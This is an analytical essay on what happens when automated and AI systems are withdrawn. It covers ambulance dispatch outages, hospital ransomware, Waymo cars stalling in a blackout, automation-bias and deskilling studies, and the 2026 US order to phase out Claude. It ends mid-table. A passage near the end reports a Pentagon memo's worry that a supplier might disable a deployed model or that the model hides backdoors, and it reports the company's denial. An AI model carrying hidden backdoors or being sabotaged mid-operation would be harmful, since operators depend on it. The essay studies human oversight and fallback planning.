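London's ambulance service has lost the use of its dispatch software at least a dozen times since 1992. Records of these outages show that the usefulness of a paper fallback depends heavily on the circumstances.

The first and most famous failure happened while the software was still running. On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service moved to fully computerised dispatch. Until then, staff had kept a printed copy of each call and could overrule the computer's choice of ambulance. Managers removed the paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the computer's choices. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the computer mostly did what its designers intended, but needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was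 free.

When a crew's radio message failed to arrive, the dispatch computer lost track of an available ambulance and sent one from further away, or sent two to the same patient. These errors produced warning messages, unanswered warnings produced more, and the growing list slowed the computer down. Patients who had waited too long rang again, which tied up the call-takers. The ambulance service carried fewer patients on each of the two days of the failure than on an average day that month, so the failure itself caused much of the apparent surge in demand.

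The service recovered by disabling only part of the system. Staff kept the software for taking calls and finding addresses, but went back to printing the details and choosing ambulances themselves. On 28 October a minister told Parliament that the control room would also speak directly to crews where necessary (Hansard, 1992). On 4 November a minor programming error crashed the computer completely. Nobody had properly tested the automatic switch to the backup machine, and it failed. Operators had to use pen and paper, The Independent reported.

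Sources disagree about the harm. *Safety failure*, an account on a University of Cambridge website, repeats a belief that about 20 people died as a result. The official inquiry stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. According to The Independent, the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts by the time the inquiry reported, and people may have mistaken the number of hearings for the number of deaths. The lack of a coroner's finding doesn't prove that the delays were harmless, since it is hard to show that a particular patient would have survived with faster help.

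In 2017 the London Ambulance Service worked on paper during planned maintenance and, without warning, on its busiest night. Its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) explains that an upgrade 18 months before the outage had stopped a database from properly clearing its "recycle bin". Under heavy use on New Year's Day, managing the bin took up all the database's computing capacity. Like the clock error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran, the fault had built up unnoticed and surfaced when people needed the system most.

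Staff switched to a card index with the same triage questions as the software. They had trained on it, but it was much slower, and they could not keep up with the calls. The service regularly takes more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 on a normal night. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy with their own New Year's calls and could give only limited help. Other agencies answered 494 calls.

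Engineers had the computer running again within 90 minutes, but returning to normal took another four hours because staff had to copy the paper records back into it while new calls kept arriving. One patient who died may have had treatment delayed. The call started in the second-highest priority group. Staff raised the priority when the patient got worse, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. The service left it to the coroner to decide whether the delay mattered.

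On 26 April the service went back to paper for planned maintenance, starting overnight. The upgrade failed, so engineers restored the previous version and staff stayed on paper until 1.30 p.m. The service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances.

The service's figures suggest that staff working on paper could handle roughly 235 calls an hour, the normal rate outside the quiet night period, but not the 415 or so an hour that came in on New Year's Day. The two occasions also differed in more than call volume, because staff in April knew what was coming and the service had brought in extra people for New Year.

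Suppose staff can handle 300 calls an hour on paper and 500 by computer. At 235 calls an hour, no queue forms on paper. At 415, the queue grows by 115 calls an hour and reaches about 170 after an hour and a half. Once the computer returns, staff can clear only 85 waiting calls an hour on top of the new ones, so the queue lasts about two more hours. A fallback that works in a quiet test can therefore fail badly in a crisis.

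The service had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, and eight had no reported effect, unlike the one on New Year's Day. Anyone who judged working on paper by those eight would have trusted it too much. After 2017 the service planned enough maintenance periods for each of its five shifts to work on paper about once every two years. That is not much practice, but it lets staff rehearse with real calls at a time the service chooses.

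### What ransomware does to hospital patients

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. A hospital under attack can lose access to patient records, scans, laboratory systems and equipment for giving drugs, all at once. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates how many patients die as a result, using claims data from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people.

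Patients in hospital when an attack begins tend to be sicker than those who went home earlier, because sicker people stay longer, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains how they dealt with this. They made the same comparison at unattacked hospitals in the same state, leaving out those close enough to receive diverted patients. The gap at the unattacked hospitals shows how much of the difference comes from sicker patients staying longer. They subtracted it from the gap at the attacked hospitals and attributed the rest to the attack.

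This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if attackers don't choose moments when patients are already getting sicker. In the study, neither patient numbers nor death rates in the preceding week predicted when an attack would come.

Neprash and colleagues' latest estimate is that an attack raises the death rate among patients already in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of about 3.7 per cent. The figures in their appendix imply a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 2.13 points. The estimate amounts to one extra death for every 79 such patients, with a range from one in 244 to one in 47. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, the estimate was 1.40 points, with an interval of 0.52 to 2.28.

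There is fairly good evidence that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Leaving out two very large attacks lowers the main estimate to 1.15 points and widens the interval until it just includes zero. The working paper's main estimate was only 0.77 points. The later version compares attacked hospitals with a more closely matched group, which may explain why its estimate is higher. The working paper also found no rise in deaths when it counted everyone who died within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during an attack might have died soon afterwards anyway, or the 30-day count may include so many unrelated deaths that it hides the effect.

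Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, ambulance arrivals fell by 26 per cent and Medicare payments for outpatient scans by 44 per cent. Patients died at a higher rate, even though the number of clinicians at work showed no change comparable to these falls.

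### Neighbours and shared suppliers

Most patients turned away by hospitals under attack went to other hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a nearby hospital group in 2021. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose from 1,741 to 2,354, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. The study had no comparison city, so some of the increase may reflect patients returning to hospital as the pandemic eased.

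Longer waits don't necessarily mean more deaths. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. The estimated increase for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.16 to 0.42. This interval excludes an effect as large as the main estimate for the attacked hospitals, but the estimate doesn't include people who were still in the waiting room.

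A rural hospital may have no neighbour close enough to help. Neprash is now leading a study of ransomware attacks on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

Neighbouring hospitals are also little help to each other when they all use the same supplier. On 3 June 2024, criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals still had their own computers and staff, but couldn't get most test results at normal speed. Matching blood for transfusions became so slow that they relied on type O, which most patients can receive, and the National Health Service (NHS) appealed for donors. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures.

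In June 2025, the trust that runs King's College Hospital said a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust investigated and named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors. NHS figures reported earlier that year included two cases of severe harm and more than a hundred less serious ones. These are cases that staff noticed and reported, so they can't be compared directly with the American estimate, which includes deaths that nobody on the ward connected to an attack.

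The Synnovis outage is the closest of these cases to the sudden withdrawal of an AI service, because the hospitals lost a service that an outside company provided and couldn't restore it themselves. But blood tests can be done manually. If several hospitals used one company's AI to read scans, their fallback would depend on how many radiologists they still employed.

### The cars that waited for instructions

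On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars can usually handle this alone, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That day, so many cars asked at once that the remote workers couldn't keep up.

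Over 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two themselves. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. The outage therefore increased the cars' need for human help and may have made it harder for them to contact anyone. Testing the cars against a single broken traffic light would not have revealed either problem.

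Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. If that figure counts individual crossings, and each stalled car failed at one more, about one attempt in six failed. Waymo would not tell city officials how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many extra staff would have prevented the jam.

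Stopping the whole service also took hours. The power failed at about 1.09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and had cars back on the road the next afternoon. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive. This controlled stop was much safer than halting each car wherever it was, but by then many cars were already in the way.

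Waymo has since updated the software so that its cars account for widespread power cuts. It also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. The software change reduces the number of requests for human checks, which is more promising than adding people to answer them, because a bigger disaster could overwhelm any reasonable number of staff. But cars will also cross more dark intersections without a human check, and in an earthquake, debris could make some of those crossings unsafe.

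### Why an AI tool may be easier or harder to lose

Almost all staff use a hospital's records system or a city's dispatch software, whereas many AI tools only supplement such systems. If software that transcribes emergency calls stops, the call-taker can still hear the caller and type. In a Danish trial, an AI that listened to calls for signs of cardiac arrest didn't significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of it, so losing that tool might do little harm. The ransomware figures would greatly overstate the danger of losing a tool like that.

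These cases could also understate the danger. The attacked hospitals still had their clinicians, and London's control room still had its call-takers, but a service that brings in AI to save money may have let those people go. The table shows the effect on an invented control room that needs 40 call-takers at its busiest hour. The room either adds an AI transcriber and keeps all 40, or has an AI answer routine calls and keeps only 24. Working on paper makes each call take 50% longer.

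| What stops | Call-takers left | Share of busiest-hour calls they can handle |
|---|---|---|
| AI transcriber | 40 | 100% |
| Dispatch software | 40 | 67% |
| AI that answers routine calls | 24 | 60% |
| Dispatch software and the AI that answers routine calls | 24 | 40% |

Losing the AI that answers calls does slightly more damage than losing the whole dispatch system, even though the remaining staff still have working computers. Paper cards can't make up for the lost AI, because the dispatch room has too few people to answer calls. The service could call in off-duty staff or send calls to another city, but rerouting fails if that city relies on the same AI.

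Staff may also come to rely on the software over time, even without job cuts. Nurses who have sepsis alerts might check low-risk patients less often. If the alerts then stopped, those patients would be worse off than before the hospital bought the software. A hospital can measure this by switching off the alerts on a few wards for a short planned period, with extra nurses on duty, and comparing how quickly staff spot sepsis there and on the other wards.

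## Experiments and war games with human operators

For more than 40 years, psychologists have studied how people perform when they are given an automated aid that is then taken away or made to give wrong answers. These experiments can isolate a cause better than an accident inquiry can, because the researcher decides who gets the aid and when it fails. But most participants were students doing simulated tasks, with no lives at stake.

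### What a person needs in order to take over

Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that these tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest of them. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but the argument applies to any system with a human fallback.

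Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A once-skilled operator who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot too, and then struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

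Operators who take over from an automated system also need to know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who takes over from software without warning has no time to do this. The dispatcher may know how to choose an ambulance but not which crews are free or which callers have already rung twice.

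Third, operators need a deeper understanding of how the system behaves, so that they can act when no written procedure fits. People develop this understanding by controlling the system and seeing the results, and they retain little of it from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same knowledge. Soldiers who learn their jobs on Maven are in the same position as those successors.

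Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Industrial plants therefore use automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Having operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

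Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore thought that automatic systems should "fail obviously" rather than get gradually worse. This doesn't rule out withdrawing a system in steps, as long as the operators know about each step, because the danger is a loss of accuracy that doesn't show on the screen.

Her remedies depend mainly on how much time people have. The last column of the table adds examples from military and emergency work.

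| Situation | Remedy | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | A survey drone lands in an empty field |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let people diagnose the fault and take over | A headquarters pauses its targeting software |
| People have time to act but not to work out what to do | Drill the response until it is automatic | Call-takers switch to paper cards |
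| The failure does its harm within seconds | Build a reliable automatic response | A second computer takes over a ship's gun |

For the last row, Bainbridge added that designers shouldn't build the process if they can't make a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, but a navy under missile attack doesn't have that option.

She also observed that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training. Operators of a system that fails every week can practise taking over about 50 times a year, but if it fails only once in five years, many of them will never have done it. She thought drills that depend on fast, accurate reactions needed a realistic simulator, although a crude one could teach the basic behaviour of a process.

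### Does more automation make its loss worse?

Bainbridge's paper explains why taking over is difficult, but not how the difficulty changes as machines do more of the work. Later experiments compared different amounts of automation. Participants typically manage a simulated plant or a group of drones, and the researchers then make the automation fail.

In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of these experiments and found that with more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

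The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to +1. A score of +1 would mean that every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 that every increase made it worse. The average was +0.51 in the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, and −0.34 in the nine where people had to do the task by hand after the automation failed completely. People also tended to understand the situation less well when more was automated (an average of −0.29), though results on this were inconsistent across experiments.

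The kind of help mattered more than the amount. Some aids only collect and interpret information, while others recommend or choose an action. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People who still chose the action themselves seemed to keep enough understanding to continue without the aid.

For Maven, this suggests that staff would cope better with losing the yellow boxes that mark possible targets than with losing a tool that proposes what to strike and with which weapon, provided that staff with the boxes had still been making those choices themselves. But not all six experiments included a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very little data. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, not whether targeting would slow down by 5 per cent or by half.

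*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation of a weapons task with an arrangement in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept that control. This is a small piece of evidence for human approval on grounds of performance as well as ethics, although faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that pilots make better decisions about whom to shoot.

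Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and professionals may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator of their control room. More automation improved the crews' grasp of the situation, and the expected drop in performance after a failure didn't appear. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

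Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested how crews handled a failed valve in the plant, not a failure of the automation, which was a computer system that guided crews through procedures. The guidance kept working, so more of it might well have helped the crews deal with the valve. They also noted that the experiment had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may have been too few to detect an effect. When asked, the crews reported feeling more out of touch at higher levels of automation.

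The objection about the valve is a good one for the case of disabling a system. The nuclear crews were in a similar position to an air defence crew whose launcher jams while its computer keeps running, not to one that loses its computer. The 2014 analysis therefore studied a more relevant event than the simulator study did, though with less relevant people. Jamieson and Skraaning also have a broader objection, which a better experiment might not settle. They agree with Charles Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that laboratory averages can predict performance in complex systems. Even Wickens and colleagues accept that how far their result applies to real work is still an open question.

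### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Overriding a system requires a person to notice a mistake while the system is still running. Automation bias can prevent this through errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, or errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation. The largest military-themed experiments have measured only errors of commission.

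*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

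After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answers. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. These variations made eight combinations, and a ninth group of rounds had no advice.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after its advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not to recognise its limits.

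That doesn't establish that a short AI course would make soldiers more gullible, because the researchers didn't assign people to learn about AI, and other differences between the groups could explain the curve. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser.

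Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. Training people to identify aircraft by hand may therefore both prepare them to take over and give them a reason to doubt a bad recommendation. It could also make them reject good advice, so the accuracy of the advice matters.

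In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. To study mistakes, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

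| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer after AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row answers the practical question best because it covers only cases in which the advice was bad. The ranges around those estimates, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap, which is good evidence of a difference. The difference is harder to explain, because the cadets had more training in both AI and military decisions but were also much better at the task and took the survey three years later. It remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores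 and knowledge of AI, though no adjustment can separate what West Point teaches from the kind of student it admits. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That is probably an overstatement. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four-ninths of rounds, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

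Automation bias may be more common in a real headquarters than the experiment's figures suggest. The experiment chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, whereas a system in military use should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen many correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. The rates also can't be used as the human error rate in the off-switch game, the model of a robot that decides whether to wait for a person, because they leave out people who were wrong before they received any advice.

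Some apparent automation bias comes from following orders. Keating cites a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of the early reporting. They read later coverage as showing that soldiers used Lavender according to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, training soldiers to be more sceptical would not have fixed the problem, because their commanders had already accepted the errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, since the Army had trained them to trust their software.

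### How quickly skills fade

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills deteriorate is easier to test in medicine than in combat, because doctors do the same procedure many times and record the results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the video while the doctor examines the patient.

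The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors were experienced, so skill loss may not be limited to beginners.

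The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use it. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. Critics also pointed out that the doctors were busier, since the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

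Doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, which was still below the original rate. One explanation is that their own skills had declined and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Another is that busier clinics or healthier patients lowered the rate both with and without AI. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then test them all without it on the same videos.

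Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have started to search less carefully because they expected a marker to appear. If so, returning to unaided work would be easier, since a habit of attention could return much faster than a lost skill. An ambulance service could test how quickly its staff recover by comparing their performance in the first hour without a tool with their performance in the tenth. A short drill at the start of an outage might be enough if they recover quickly, but a slow recovery would call for regular practice throughout the year.

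### What dispatchers lose without an alert

A randomised trial gives a better estimate of what a service loses when an AI tool becomes unavailable, because chance alone determines which cases get the tool. Copenhagen's emergency service ran such a trial in 2018 and 2019, using software that monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Early recognition lets the dispatcher tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

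*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 5,242 calls flagged by machine-learning software. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of these calls, chosen at random, and no alert for the rest. They recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5 per cent).

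The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A standard calculation from those counts gives a range from about 7 points better with the alert to nearly 2 points worse. Switching off the software would therefore have led Copenhagen's dispatchers to miss between zero and 7 more cardiac arrests for every 100 it flagged. The trial rules out a disastrous loss, but losses near the top of that range would still matter in a large city.

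The software by itself detected more arrests than unaided dispatchers did, but using it brought only a small benefit. False alerts may explain this. Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers had reason to trust their own judgement, much as the operator on the Stark silenced an alarm that went off too often. A tool can therefore perform very well in a technical test even if losing it would leave a service almost no worse off.

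But the trial measured the effect of losing alerts under favourable conditions. Dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts throughout, so they kept practising unaided recognition. After years of alerts on every suspicious call, they might come to rely on the software, as nurses might with sepsis alerts. The trial also used an older form of machine learning. A newer model with fewer false alerts might help more, so losing it would probably do more harm.

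### What leaders do when they fear losing control

All these experiments begin when the machine fails or makes a mistake. Leaders may act earlier if they think an enemy is about to cut them off from their own forces. Researchers can observe few real cases, so they use war games, in which people play leaders in an invented crisis.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game run repeatedly with a total of 580 players, including people with experience in government, the armed forces and industry. Players acted as the leaders of an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and whether they had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's command system. Some teams had both conditions, some had one and some had neither.

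Players who might lose control of their nuclear weapons didn't use them before that could happen, contrary to a long-standing fear about leaders in that position. But this vulnerability encouraged teams to authorize commanders in advance to launch, or to automate part of the launch process, so that an attack on the command system couldn't prevent retaliation. The researchers thought the teams with the cyber weapon posed a greater danger, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

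Delegation favours "always" over "never" in the always/never problem. It is also hard to undo, because a leader who delegates for fear of losing the communications link needs that same link to take the authority back. Leaders could instead invest in a second link that shares nothing with the first, which would reduce the pressure to delegate.

Comparing versions of the game makes this result stronger evidence than a single game could provide. Even so, 580 players provide less evidence than 580 separate decisions would, because team members decide together. If teams averaged five players, there would be 116 teams, with 58 told about a vulnerability and 58 not. If about 30 per cent of teams delegated, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Games of this size can detect large changes in behaviour but could easily miss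 small ones, which can matter a great deal with nuclear weapons.

Conventional weapons pose a related problem. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), from the research organisation RAND, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

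If rivals treat automatic mode as a sign of commitment, switching it off may look like backing down. A commander with a technical reason to disable a system could then have a political reason to leave it on. Governments could ease this dilemma by agreeing in peacetime that either side may return its weapons to human approval without conceding anything. That proposal goes well beyond the evidence, though. RAND's game was a single exploratory exercise with no comparison group, so it can show that a sequence of events is plausible but not how often it would happen.

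Players also know that nobody will die, and they usually finish the same day. They may take more risks than a real minister would, or decide more calmly than someone who hasn't slept for three nights. Armed forces could make their regular exercises more realistic by cutting a headquarters off from its command system without warning. Observers could then record how long the staff take to notice, what they try first, and whether the commander gives authority to junior officers before anyone knows what failed.

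## AI services withdrawn by suppliers and governments

In 2026 the Pentagon went through a slower, unplanned version of that exercise. On 27 February, the day before American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the language model behind Maven's text tools. The armed forces had six months to replace it and used it in the war in the meantime.

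### Two restrictions in a contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's rules were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

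That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data on Americans, and that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably.

At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

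According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in the dispute, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. The Pentagon's hypothetical example was a missile attack on the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so spending ten minutes finding the right person at the company would use up about a third of that time.

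The example is weaker than it sounds, because missile interceptors don't need a language model to launch. Destroying an incoming warhead also kills nobody, so the ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not have applied. The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce them or directly see how the military used Claude, so an officer in a real emergency could have gone ahead and dealt with any legal dispute later. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond those usage rules.

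The objection still has some merit, because an officer who believes he needs a company's permission may lose minutes trying to get it, even if nothing would have stopped him from acting without it. A contract that listed the emergency exceptions in advance would have dealt with this.

### Stopping overnight and stopping in six months

Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Most of the civilian agencies that Lin describes acted within days. The General Services Administration, which offers AI models to other agencies through a shared service, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.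 At the health department, managers told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an organisation would ideally do before losing the system.

Civilian agencies could probably stop using Claude quickly because few of their essential tasks depended on it. The disruption that contractors' trade associations described to the court was commercial: cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and products that needed re-engineering. The cut-off was also brief. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the government's measures in her case. The administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to continue using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). An office could therefore have lost Claude, started looking for a substitute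 and been free to use Claude again within about six weeks.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a 6 March memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could exempt only mission-critical work that had "no viable alternative" and a plan for managing the risk. The military kept using Claude in the war because it had no substitute ready.

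The Pentagon therefore kept using a product it called an unacceptable risk, even during a war. Heavy dependence could explain this, since it raises the threshold in the earlier stopping rule. Lin preferred the explanation that officials did not really believe in the danger. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying "I think we are very close here". The government also later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence.

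Both explanations may be right. Even on Lin's view, the six months are some evidence that the department depended on Claude. If it could easily have done without Claude, it would have had little reason to wait.

### Who can switch off a delivered model

The Pentagon based its formal case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also thought the model could degrade as the company introduced new data.

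In its reply to a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said that it can't see how people use a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it has no "kill switch" or other technical way to control it (Axios, *Anthropic*). The government produced no evidence against this in California, and Lin wrote that the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access.

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers and the programs that run it, so whoever controls the computers it is stored on decides whether it runs. For classified work, Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it before anyone may use it in operations.

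After that, Anthropic can't patch the copy remotely. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, deliver it and wait for the department to test and approve it. Claude Gov scores users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring can't block an answer.

The table sets this arrangement beside other common ones. Individual contracts vary.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it at once | What influence the supplier keeps |
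|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's own servers | The supplier | It can change or replace the model at any time |
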